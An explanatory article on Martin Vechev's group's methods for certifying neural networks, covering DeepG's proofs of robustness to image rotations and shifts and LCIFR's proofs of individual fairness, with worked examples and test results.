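# Martin Vechev's group on certifying geometric robustness and individual fairness

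## What a certificate proves, and why small changes to pixels are not enough

A neural network is a program that computes its answers through layers of simple arithmetic units, using weights learned from examples. Certifying a network means proving how it behaves on every input in a given set. Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich, the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab, has worked on such proofs for years. Two of its papers extend them beyond their usual subject, tiny changes to pixel values. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), by Balunović, Baader and colleagues, introduces DeepG, a method whose proofs cover rotated, shifted or rescaled images. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (2020), by Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, introduces LCIFR, a method whose proofs cover people who count as similar under a stated rule.

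### Testing and certifying

A test runs the network on particular inputs. The most demanding tests are attacks, in which the tester starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and searches for a slightly altered version that it gets wrong. Finding one proves that the network is not robust to small changes to that image. A failed search is only weak evidence of robustness, because a better one might have succeeded. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point to several published defences that seemed robust to the attacks of their day but failed against later ones.

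How vulnerable a classifier appears to rotations and shifts depends heavily on the search method. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the image's size. They searched for harmful combinations by following the gradient of the network's error, by random sampling, and by trying every point on a grid of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 combinations in all. Under the grid search, the accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST (handwritten digits), from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet (larger photographs). Gradient search, which works well for small pixel changes, was much less effective here. The grid search also leaves gaps, because angles vary continuously and infinitely many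 images between neighbouring grid points remain untested.

A certificate is a proof that the network gives the same answer on every input in a stated set. Checking the inputs one by one can be infeasible even when the set is finite. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) note that allowing each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image just two values already gives 2^784 images. A certificate does not show that the answer is correct, so Balunović and colleagues first discard the images that their network misclassifies without any transformation.

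An attempt to certify an input ends with a certificate, a counterexample, or no decision. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe how the annual competition for verification tools scores these outcomes. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and a wrong result loses 150. The large penalty reflects the fact that a tool is still useful if it often gives up, but not if it sometimes "proves" falsehoods.

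A certified rate is a lower bound on a network's robustness. If a method certifies 70% of the test images, the network may still be robust on the other 30%, because the method may have failed to find a proof. The rate therefore depends on the strength of the proof method as well as on the network.

### From a set of inputs to a proof

The usual procedure starts by defining the set of images precisely, for instance "this image, rotated by any angle between −10 and 10 degrees". This exact set is normally too awkward to reason about. As the angle changes, the image traces a curve through a space with one dimension per pixel. The procedure therefore encloses the curve in a relaxation, a larger set with a simpler description, such as a box. A verifier then works out, layer by layer, what values the network can produce on the relaxation and tries to prove that one class always scores highest.

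A certificate is valid only if the method is sound, meaning that the relaxation and the verifier's bounds include every possible case. A proof for the larger set then also covers the smaller set inside it. However, a property can hold for the smaller set and fail for the larger one, which causes most of the difficulty in the field.

Suppose an image has two pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a white dot slides from the first pixel to the second. When the dot has moved a fraction t of the way, the pixels have the values 1 − t and t. A classifier answers "dot" whenever the two values add up to more than 0.5. They always add up to 1, so the classifier is right at every position.

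If we bound each pixel separately, each ranges from 0 to 1, and the resulting box contains every pair of values in that range. One of these pairs is (0, 0), the black image, which the classifier correctly labels "no dot". The answer therefore varies on the box, and no verifier can prove that it is constant. The proof fails because the relaxation includes an image that the sliding dot never produces. If the bounds keep their dependence on t, the sum is (1 − t) + t = 1 and the proof takes one line.

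### Interval bounds, linear bounds and exact encodings

The same choice arises inside the network. The fastest option is to store an interval for each neuron (one of the arithmetic units), giving its lowest and highest possible value. Intervals are sound, but they don't record which neurons rise and fall together.

Linear bounds keep some of that information. In DeepPoly, the verifier that Singh and colleagues built, each neuron has an interval and two linear expressions in earlier neurons that bound its value from below and above. Weighted sums fit this form exactly, but the ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, y = max(0, x), can require approximation. If x is certainly positive or certainly negative, DeepPoly represents the ReLU exactly. If x may lie anywhere between −2 and 2, it can use 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5x + 1, which describes a triangle containing the ReLU's graph.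 To bound a later neuron, the verifier substitutes these expressions backwards through the layers until only the inputs remain, then puts in the inputs' numerical ranges.

Singh and colleagues work through a small network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two outputs, aiming to prove that the first output is always larger. DeepPoly's intervals put the first output between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. Subtracting these intervals gives a difference between −1 and 5.5, which includes negative values, so the proof fails. But one hidden neuron contributes equally to both outputs, so its contribution cancels in the difference. Applying the linear bounds to the difference itself captures this cancellation and gives a range from 1 to 4. This is looser than the true range of 1 to 3, but it proves the result because every value in it is positive.

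An exact method avoids the looseness altogether. Tjeng and colleagues turn the question into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU whose input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, they add a switch a that equals 0 or 1, with the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a).

With a = 1 these constraints force y = x, and with a = 0 they force y = 0, so the program describes the ReLU exactly. A solver then searches for an input that changes the answer, and a proof that none exists is the certificate. The difficulty is that the number of switch settings can double with every ReLU whose sign is uncertain. Tjeng and colleagues reduced this number by first proving that many ReLUs never change sign on the set of inputs being checked, which let them handle networks with more than 100,000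 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier, with every pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1, they found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate for all the others. In general, though, a solver with a time limit can also leave some inputs undecided.

These tools are still in use. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes DeepPoly as one of the most widely used certifiers of its kind. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. For smaller networks, it also uses a mixed-integer formulation.

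Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but computers round, so a proof may not strictly hold for the network as it runs. Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly to remain sound under rounding and criticise two earlier verifiers that did not. Ladner and colleagues report that whether an input very close to the decision boundary counts as a counterexample can still depend on the numerical details of how the network runs.

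### Why a norm ball does not fit

Most certification work covers a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input. In the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, no pixel may change by more than the radius. This is sensible when the radius is small, because every image in the ball looks like the original. But many other images that look like the original are far outside the ball.

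Suppose a row of black and white pixels has the values 0, 0, 1, 1. Shifting it one pixel to the right and filling in black at the left gives 0, 0, 0, 1. The third pixel has changed from 1 to 0, so an ℓ∞ ball around the original row needs radius 1 to contain the shifted one. Since pixel values only run from 0 to 1, that ball contains every image, and a certificate for it would mean that the network gives the same answer for every image.

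A shift of half a pixel still needs a ball of radius 0.5, because interpolation, which averages neighbouring pixels to produce fractional shifts, turns the pixel at the edge into 0.5. Every ball of that radius contains the uniformly grey image with all pixels at 0.5, since no value between 0 and 1 is further than 0.5 from the middle. The balls around a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 7 would therefore both contain this grey image, so no network could be certified as correct on both.

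Real photographs have softer edges, but the problem persists. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compared every image in the CIFAR-10 test set with a scaled, rotated and shifted copy, and no pair fell within the usual norm limits for similar images. A certificate for a small ball therefore leaves out the rotated images, and a ball large enough to include them is too large to certify. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that a large enough ball may contain the images produced by camera motion, but gives bounds too loose to prove anything useful. Engstrom and colleagues also found that training a network to resist small pixel changes does not make it resist rotations and shifts.

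The same problem arises even more readily with data about people. A category such as race is often recorded with one coordinate per option, with a 1 for the option that applies and 0 elsewhere. Changing the entry from the first option to the second turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0). Two coordinates change by 1, so the ball again needs radius 1. That ball also allows every other category to change, so it includes people with a different occupation, education and marital status, who were not meant to count as similar. The intended set lets race vary freely and holds the rest fixed or nearly fixed. This set is long in a few directions and thin in the others, so a ball, which has the same width in every direction, fits it poorly.

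### Individual fairness and the three parties

The idea that similar people should be treated similarly has a standard formal version, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, introduced under the name of individual fairness. Their classifier M assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, say a 70% chance of a loan offer. A function d measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and D measures how different two distributions are. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

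D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

If D is the ordinary statistical distance, two people at distance 0.1 may then face chances that differ by at most 0.1. A classifier that gives everyone the same chance always meets the condition, so fairness in this sense means little without also considering how useful the classifier is. Nearly everything else depends on the choice of d. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They concede that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is among the hardest parts of their framework.

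Ruoss and colleagues replace the distance with a rule that classifies any two people as either similar or not, and require the same decision for everyone similar to a given person. This is the special case in which d is 0 for similar pairs and 1 for all others. If people with slightly different incomes count as similar, a chain of small steps connects a low income to a high one, and a classifier that passed the test for every conceivable person along the chain would have to ignore income entirely. Any classifier that uses income must therefore fail for some people near its threshold, which is a reason to certify person by person and report a rate.

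Statistical parity, the best-known form of group fairness, instead requires that the people who receive a given decision have the same demographic make-up as the population. A lender could satisfy it by approving equal shares of two groups while choosing the most creditworthy applicants from one and deliberately unsuitable ones from the other. Reliable applicants from the second group would then lose out to less reliable ones. Individual fairness rules this out, provided that d captures creditworthiness, but approval rates may still differ between groups that differ a good deal under d. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, describe group fairness as equal outcomes and individual fairness as equal treatment.

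The same paper divides the work among three parties. A data regulator, such as a government authority, oversees fair use of the data. A data producer, such as a credit bureau, transforms people's records before passing them on. A data user, such as a bank, makes the decisions and sees only the transformed records. Ruoss and colleagues call the data user the data consumer and have the regulator define fairness. The roles are separate because the bank profits from accurate predictions and may not care how it gets them. Deleting the race column would not protect applicants from such a bank, since other entries, especially the neighbourhood, can reveal much the same information. McNamara and colleagues also object to judging transformed data by whether one particular classifier can use it to discriminate, because a bank could pick a weak classifier for the check. They want guarantees that hold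 for any decision based on the data. LCIFR divides the proof differently. The producer bounds how far apart similar people can end up after the transformation, and the consumer proves that its own classifier gives the same answer across that distance.

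## Proving that rotating or shifting an image does not change the answer

In the sliding-dot example, the box around the possible images lost the fact that both pixels depend on the dot's position. A useful relaxation for rotated images has to keep this kind of dependence for hundreds of pixels at once. DeepG does this by giving each pixel lower and upper bounds that are linear in the transformation's parameters, such as the angle.

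### How a transformed pixel gets its value

Software that rotates an image works backwards. For each pixel (x, y) of the new image, it applies the inverse transformation to find the point (u, v) of the original that lands there. This point usually falls between pixels, so bilinear interpolation averages the four pixels around it. If neighbouring pixels are one unit apart, the pixel at (i, j) gets the weight (1 − |i − u|)(1 − |j − v|), so closer pixels count for more. A contrast factor α then multiplies the average, and a brightness term β shifts it. The whole calculation is

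p(κ) = α · I(T⁻¹(x, y)) + β,

where T is the spatial transformation, I is the interpolation, and κ collects all the parameters: α, β and those of T.

Balunović and colleagues follow the pixel at (5, 1) in an image of a handwritten digit as the image rotates about its centre. They use odd integers as coordinates, so neighbouring pixels are two units apart. After a 45-degree rotation, the pixel takes its value from the point (2.83, 4.24) in the original image, which lies between the pixels at (1, 3), (3, 3), (1, 5) and (3, 5). The new value is 0.30, a weighted average of those four pixels' values in which the closest pixel, (3, 5), has about 57% of the weight.

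The earlier method for bounding such a pixel, which Singh and colleagues had used for rotations, passes intervals through each operation in turn. As the angle φ grows from 0 to π/4, the source point moves along an arc from (5, 1) to (2.83, 4.24). Its second coordinate is 5 sin φ + cos φ, which ranges from 1 to 4.24. Interval arithmetic bounds the sine and the cosine separately, ignoring that both depend on the same angle, and gets the wider range 0.71 to 4.54. Combining the intervals for the two coordinates replaces the arc with a rectangle. One corner is about 6.75 units from the centre, although the rotation keeps the point 5.1 units away. The interpolation step then has to include pixels that are far from the arc. Each operation starts from the loosened bounds of the one before, so the error accumulates.

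Computing linear bounds for each operation separately reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Balunović and colleagues built a baseline that does this by extending DeepPoly to the additions and multiplications in the formula. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, the baseline certified 14% of images, compared with none for intervals and 90% for DeepG.

### DeepG's three steps

DeepG treats the whole formula for p(κ) as a single function and bounds it once. It first cuts the parameter range into splits. For each pixel in each split, it looks for a lower bound of the form b + w·κ, where w holds one slope per parameter. It looks for the upper bound in the same way, with the signs reversed.

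The first step fits a bound to samples. DeepG draws N parameter settings κ₁, …, κ_N at random from the split, computes the pixel's value at each, and solves

minimise (1/N) Σ [p(κᵢ) − (b + w·κᵢ)]  subject to  b + w·κᵢ ≤ p(κᵢ) for every i.

This is a linear program because the unknowns b and w appear only linearly, so standard solvers can solve it exactly. The resulting lower bound lies below the pixel's value at every sample and is as close to it as possible on average. It may exceed the pixel's value between samples, so it is not yet sound.

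The second step limits how far wrong the fitted bound can be. The violation at κ is

f(κ) = b + w·κ − p(κ),

which is positive wherever the bound is too high. This function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit to how fast it can change. In a box of parameters with centre c and side lengths h₁, h₂, …, it therefore satisfies

f(κ) ≤ f(c) + ½(L₁h₁ + L₂h₂ + …),

where Lᵢ is the largest possible rate of change in the i-th parameter. DeepG finds these rates by interval arithmetic on the derivative of f. The intervals are loose here too, but the looseness mainly costs time, because the search can keep dividing boxes until the bound is tight enough. It always divides the box with the highest bound next, and it stops when no box could contain a violation more than a chosen tolerance ε above the largest one found. The output is a number v such that f(κ) ≤ v + ε throughout the split.

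The third step lowers the bound by that amount, replacing b with b − v − ε. The new bound is sound because b − v − ε + w·κ ≤ p(κ) holds for every κ in the split, including those that were not sampled.

For the pixel at (5, 1) and the split from 0 to π/4, the paper samples the angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 (in radians). The pixel's values there are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The linear program returns the line 1.07 − 0.9φ, which touches the first and last samples and passes below the other three. The line is too high at both ends of the split, where there are no samples. At φ = 0 it equals 1.07, but no pixel can exceed 1. At φ = π/4 it equals 0.36, but the pixel's value is 0.30. With a tolerance of 0.02, the search returns a violation of 0.08, so DeepG lowers the line by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.9φ. At π/4 the new line equals 0.26, which is below the pixel's value.

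DeepG passes the finished bounds to DeepPoly. Because the bounds of all the pixels refer to the same angle, DeepPoly can keep the angle as a variable in its calculation and cancel terms, as in the sliding dot example. If DeepPoly proves that the network predicts the same class for every split of the angle range, the image is certified for the whole range.

### What "asymptotically optimal" means

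The paper calls its bounds asymptotically optimal. To make this precise, it measures a lower bound by the average gap between the bound and the pixel's value:

L(w, b) = (1/V) ∫ [p(κ) − (b + w·κ)] dκ,

where the integral runs over the split and V is the split's volume. Let (w*, b*) be the sound linear bound with the smallest average gap. Theorem 1 states that for every δ > 0 there is a number N_δ such that, whenever DeepG uses more than N_δ samples, its own bound satisfies

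|L(w, b) − L(w*, b*)| < δ + ε

with high probability. The chance element affects only how tight the bound is. Soundness comes from the second and third steps and holds for any number of samples, however unlucky.

The theorem applies to one pixel in one split, and it compares DeepG's bound only with other linear bounds. If the pixel's value follows a strongly curved path, even the best linear bound leaves a wide gap. The theorem also doesn't guarantee the verification result for the network, which depends on all the pixels together and on the verifier's approximations.

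In practice, few samples are enough. For rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with scaling of up to 5%, 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01 gave a certified rate of 96.5%, and computing the bounds took 1.2 seconds. Using 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001 raised the rate to only 98.2% and took 46.1 seconds. Loosening the tolerance to 0.1 with 100 samples lowered the rate to 54.8%.

### The tests of 2019

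For each dataset, Balunović and colleagues picked 100 test images at random and kept the correctly classified ones. The networks were small, with 9,618 neurons for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 45,216 for CIFAR-10. As a simple attack, they also tried 100 random transformations of each image, looking for any that changed the network's answer. They ran the interval method with the same splits and with settings that gave it about the same running time.

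| Images and transformation | Attack succeeded | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to ±30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shift up to ±2 pixels each way | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling ±20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to ±10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
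| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

The share of undecided images varies widely. For CIFAR-10 rotations, only 1.4% of the images were neither certified nor successfully attacked. For the combination of scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness on MNIST, the attack never succeeded and DeepG certified only 34.0%, so about two thirds of the images remained undecided. Each extra parameter adds a dimension to the range, which makes it harder to split the range finely and to fit a tight linear bound over it.

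How the network was trained mattered as much as how its inputs were bounded. For shifts of up to 2 pixels on MNIST, DeepG certified 12.0% of images for a network with standard training. Data augmentation, which here meant training on randomly shifted copies of the images, raised this to 46.5%. Adding adversarial training, which also trains the network on small pixel changes chosen to cause errors, raised it to 77.0%. The random attack's success rate had already fallen to 4.0% with augmentation alone, so many of the images that DeepG could not certify for that network were probably robust. Balunović and colleagues explain the further gain by the fact that slack in the relaxation has the same effect on the verifier as noise in the pixels. A network that tolerates noise is therefore easier to certify, even if no noise is expected in use.

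The largest useful network in the tests was ResNet-Tiny, with 312,000 neurons and an accuracy of 83.8% on CIFAR-10. For rotations of up to 2 degrees, the verifier certified 91.1% of the images using DeepG's bounds, compared with 1.3% using interval bounds. The verifier took an average of 528 seconds per image.

### Cost

Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Balunović and colleagues worried about the amount of computation required. One called the networks extremely small and doubted that the method would scale. The other pointed out that DeepG must solve a linear program and run a search for every pixel in every split, and suggested accepting a looser correction in the second step and using the time saved to split the parameter range more finely. After the authors' reply, the same reviewer judged the method's scale in line with other formal verification and raised the score. For the large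 networks, computing the bounds took about 25 seconds, while the verifier took many minutes.

In April 2026, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, described a much faster version, Super-DeepG, in *Certified geometric robustness*. Engineers there want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Super-DeepG keeps the three steps but removes the repeated searching. In the fit, the best line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise one could raise it and shrink the gap. With a single parameter, such as an angle, the method therefore uses a short formula to compute the best slope through each sample, then keeps the best of the resulting lines. For the correction, it replaces the search with a fixed grid of N equal cells. It evaluates the gap between pixel and line at the centre of every cell, takes the smallest, and subtracts L·(width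 of the split)/(2N), the most by which the gap could shrink between a centre and the edge of its cell. Both calculations run for all pixels in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

On DeepG's MNIST network, with rotations of up to 30 degrees split into 1-degree intervals, the time per image fell from 210.72 to 0.40 seconds, and both methods certified 98 of 100 images. Part of this 526-fold gain comes from hardware, since DeepG has no GPU version and ran on a CPU, more slowly than in its original tests, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

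The speed makes finer splits practical. The network classified 98 of the 100 images correctly. With splits of 6 degrees, both methods certified 86 of them, matching the 87.8% from 2019. With splits of 1 degree, both certified all 98. The network was therefore robust on the other 12 images too, and the relaxation had prevented their certification with the coarser splits. The finer splits also allowed a coarser grid inside each one, with 250 cells instead of 14,500, without losing any certificates. This is close to what the reviewer had proposed in 2019.

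Larger images remain hard to certify. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, at 3.73 seconds each. The network had not been trained to withstand rotations. It classified 59 of the 100 unrotated images correctly, so 41 of those 59 received no certificate.

Other groups changed different parts of the procedure. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) bounded each pixel with several line segments instead of one and certified 92.9% on the MNIST rotations, although plain linear bounds with their stronger verifier already gave 90.8%. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) trained networks so that fast interval bounds suffice, and certified 94.2% of all 10,000 MNIST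 test images for the same rotations in under a thousandth of a second each. Their method depends on that training. On DeepG's CIFAR-10 network, Cohen and colleagues found that the interval verifier certified only 23% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

Vechev's group also tried randomized smoothing, which certifies a model of any size by adding random noise to its input many times. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) adapted it to rotations and shifts in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. However, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and Yang and colleagues note that classifying one image can take up to 10,000 runs of the network.

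### Who decides which transformations preserve meaning

The reviewer who doubted DeepG's scale also asked where the paper defines similarity. A transformation, unlike a tiny change to the pixels, can alter what an image shows. The reviewer gave the example of a 2 that looks like a 5 when mirrored.

DeepG's user chooses a range of transformations, and the proof covers that range whether or not the transformed images still show the same thing. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a certificate covering every angle for a picture of a 6 would prove that the network mistakes a 9 for a 6. Limiting the range to 30 degrees is a human judgement about digits, and other images need other limits. A quarter turn can change the meaning of an arrow on a road sign, while a microscope image of a cell has no natural upright position.

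### Deformations and camera motion

Rotation and scaling move all the pixels according to one or two numbers, but real distortions can be less regular. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) covers distortions in which each pixel moves separately by up to a distance δ, while the movements of neighbouring pixels differ by at most γ in each direction. For one MNIST network and movements of up to 0.4 pixels, adding the limit γ = 0.001 raised the certified rate with DeepPoly from 6% to 77%, though a limit this strict allows little more than a shift of the whole image.

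In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) split a simulated scene into parts, such as the two arms of a swinging robot, and used DeepG to bound the pixels of each part under its own rotation or shift. They then combined the parts into one image and bounded the controller's action and the system's next state. The method needs a scene that divides cleanly into parts and a known model of how the system moves, so it suits simulations better than camera footage.

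In May 2026, Durand and colleagues, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, extended this kind of proof to movements of the camera itself. When a camera moves, its picture of a flat surface changes by a homography, a mapping that keeps straight lines straight but can change their angles and relative lengths. A point (u₀, v₀) moves to a position whose first coordinate is

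u = (H₁₁u₀ + H₁₂v₀ + H₁₃) / (H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃),

and the second coordinate has the same denominator. The division produces perspective, in which distant things look smaller, and no combination of rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing can reproduce it. It also creates a difficulty for the proof, because the rate of change has no limit where the denominator reaches zero. For a camera turning left or right, Durand and colleagues found that this happens only beyond about 72 degrees, far outside the range they verify. Within the range, they derive a formula for each pixel's value from the camera's position and angle. They then sample, fit and correct as DeepG does, using the segmented bounds of Batten and colleagues and a verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming.

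The method assumes a mostly flat scene, such as a traffic sign or a runway, with nothing in front of it that would shift against the background. On benchmark networks from the verification competition, it certified 25% of MNIST images and 7% of CIFAR-10 images for turns of up to 5 degrees to one side. It certified no traffic signs, although 178 of those attempts timed out. The certification rate also depends on what fills the strip that a turn exposes at the edge of the image. For CIFAR-10 and turns of up to 2.5 degrees, the method certified 34% of images with a black strip and 42% with a strip that repeated the border pixels.

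Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that judges from a camera image whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide between landing and going around. Their method certified 16% of the test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. These rates are lower bounds on the classifier's actual robustness. The classifier had not been trained for robustness, and such training had made a large difference to DeepG's results on MNIST. Durand and colleagues propose it as future work.

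## Proving that similar people get the same decision

LCIFR uses the data regulator's similarity rule to describe the set of people that a proof has to cover, just as a DeepG user describes a set of images by a range of angles or shifts.

### The rule as a formula

The main example that Ruoss and colleagues use is a rule under which a person x′ is similar to x if

φ(x, x′): xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every category i except race, and |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| ≤ α for every numerical attribute j.

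Race doesn't appear in the formula, so two similar people can be of any race. Ruoss and colleagues rescale each numerical attribute to a standard deviation of 1. With α = 0.3, two similar people in their US census data may then differ in age by up to about four years.

A regulator can build other rules by joining comparisons (=, ≠, <, ≤) with "and", "or" and "not". Each side of a comparison must be a linear function of the attributes, because the certificate relies on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which cannot exactly express functions such as squares. Using "or" allows conditional rules. For example, one rule treats two people below the median age of 37 as similar if their ages differ by less than 2.6 years, and two people above it as similar if their ages differ by less than 5.3 years. Another rule ranks law students by grades within their own racial group. It treats two students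 from different groups as similar if their ranks differ by less than 24, even if their grades are far apart.

### Training the encoder

The producer trains an encoder f, a neural network that turns a person's data into a latent representation. Similar people should end up close together:

φ(x, x′) ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ δ,

where the producer and the consumer agree on δ beforehand. This formula is either true or false, but training by gradient descent needs a number that shrinks gradually as the network improves. An earlier system from Vechev's group, which Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, introduced, translates a formula into such a number, called a loss:

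- L(a ≤ b) = max(a − b, 0)
- L(A and B) = L(A) + L(B)
- L(A or B) = L(A) · L(B)

The loss is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the formula holds. DL2 translates "and" into a sum of losses, which is zero only if both parts are zero, and "or" into a product, which is zero if either part is. It handles "not" by rewriting the formula first, so that "not a ≤ b" becomes "b < a".

Fischer and colleagues used an "or" constraint to train a photo classifier to give either a very small or a very large probability that a picture shows people. If the limits are 0.05 and 0.95, a probability of 0.3 has a loss of 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.1625, and gradient descent lowers the probability towards 0.05.

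"If similar, then close" means the same as "not similar, or close", so the loss for LCIFR's formula is

L(not φ) · max(‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ − δ, 0).

Training alternates between two stages. For each person x, the producer first searches for a similar person x′ whom the encoder places more than δ away from x. The search follows the gradient for 25 steps and moves x′ back into the set of similar people whenever it leaves. The producer then adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss for that pair.

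Categories are awkward for such a search because each option has its own entry. If each entry could change by up to 0.3, the search would never reach another race, and if each could change by up to 0.9, the search would allow meaningless combinations such as (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Ruoss and colleagues instead let the entries take any values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The search may pass through mixtures of races, but the later proof covers only single races.

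An encoder that sent everyone to the same point would satisfy the formula perfectly and be useless. The producer therefore also trains a classifier on the latent representation and minimises

classification loss + γ · fairness loss.

The weight γ sets the balance between accuracy and certified fairness. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Ruoss and colleagues gave figures for Crime, a dataset on US communities. With γ = 0, the model's accuracy was 84.4% and 6.2% of the communities received a certificate. With γ = 5, accuracy was the same and the certified rate rose to 61.3%. With γ = 20, every community received a certificate, but accuracy fell to 50.8% because the model defaulted to predicting the more common label. They advise producers to raise γ until accuracy drops below what they need.

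Training of this kind proves nothing by itself, even when the search stops finding counterexamples. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) used DL2 to train networks on pictures of clothing, with the requirement that small pixel changes never make a garment look more like footwear, or the reverse. A search found counterexamples for only 0.2% of the test images. A verifier then checked a sample of the test images, with 30 seconds for each. It proved the requirement for 31.0%, found counterexamples for about a third, and left 36.6% undecided. Using their own translation of logic into a loss instead of DL2 raised the proved share above 80%.

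### A certificate in two halves

After training, the producer takes a person x with latent representation z = f(x) and computes

ε = max ‖f(x′) − z‖∞ over all x′ similar to x.

ε is the largest distance that the encoder actually puts between this person and anyone similar, whereas δ was a target for everyone. The set of similar people is usually infinite, but a MILP can describe it exactly. Each numerical attribute becomes a variable that ranges from xⱼ − α to xⱼ + α. Each category becomes a group of variables that equal 0 or 1 and add up to 1. An "or" in the rule adds two more 0-or-1 variables, at least one of which must be 1. For the encoder's ReLUs, the producer uses the switches of Tjeng and colleagues. The solver finds the largest possible change in each latent coordinate, and ε is the largest of these changes.

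The producer sends z and ε to the consumer, whose classifier h gives each label a score. If h gives z the label y, the consumer tries to prove that

max [h_y′(z′) − h_y(z′)] < 0 over all z′ with ‖z′ − z‖∞ ≤ ε

for every other label y′. This is the usual robustness problem for a norm ball, which existing verifiers can handle.

Let M be the whole model, which applies the encoder and then the classifier. In Theorem 1, Ruoss and colleagues prove that if the inequality holds for every other label, then M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ similar to x. This follows because the encoder places every similar person inside the ball around z, by the definition of ε, and the classifier gives the same label throughout the ball.

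The consumer can complete the proof without the rule or the original data, because ε contains all the information about them that the proof requires. The same ε works for any classifier trained on the same latent representation, but each new applicant needs a new ε. By contrast, McNamara and colleagues' guarantees depend on population statistics and hold for a new person only with a certain probability.

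As an example with invented numbers, suppose the encoder computes a single value, z = 0.5·income + 0.1·gender, where income is rescaled and gender is 0 or 1. The rule allows incomes to differ by up to 0.3 and leaves gender free. A person with income 0.2 and gender 0 has z = 0.10. Similar people have incomes between −0.1 and 0.5, so their latent values lie between −0.05 and 0.35. The furthest of these is 0.25 from 0.10, so ε = 0.25 and the ball runs from −0.15 to 0.35.

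If the consumer approves everyone above −0.20, the whole ball is approved and the applicant receives a certificate. With a threshold of −0.10, every similar person is still approved, because none has a value below −0.05. But the proof fails, because the ball also contains values between −0.15 and −0.10, which the classifier rejects. With a threshold of 0.15, the decision is actually unfair under the rule, because the applicant is rejected while someone with the same income and the other gender has z = 0.20 and is approved.

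The case with threshold −0.10 stays undecided only because a ball must extend equally far in both directions. Sending the two end points instead of a radius would settle this case. With many latent coordinates, though, even a box with exact end points can contain combinations of values that no similar person has.

### The tests of 2020

Ruoss and colleagues tested LCIFR on six datasets, which are used to predict a person's income (Adult), reoffending (Compas), credit risk (German), patients' ten-year mortality (Health), bar exam results (Law School) and the rate of violent crime in a community (Crime). Much of the data was already old. In *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) date the German records to 1973–1975, Law School to 1991 and Adult to 1994.

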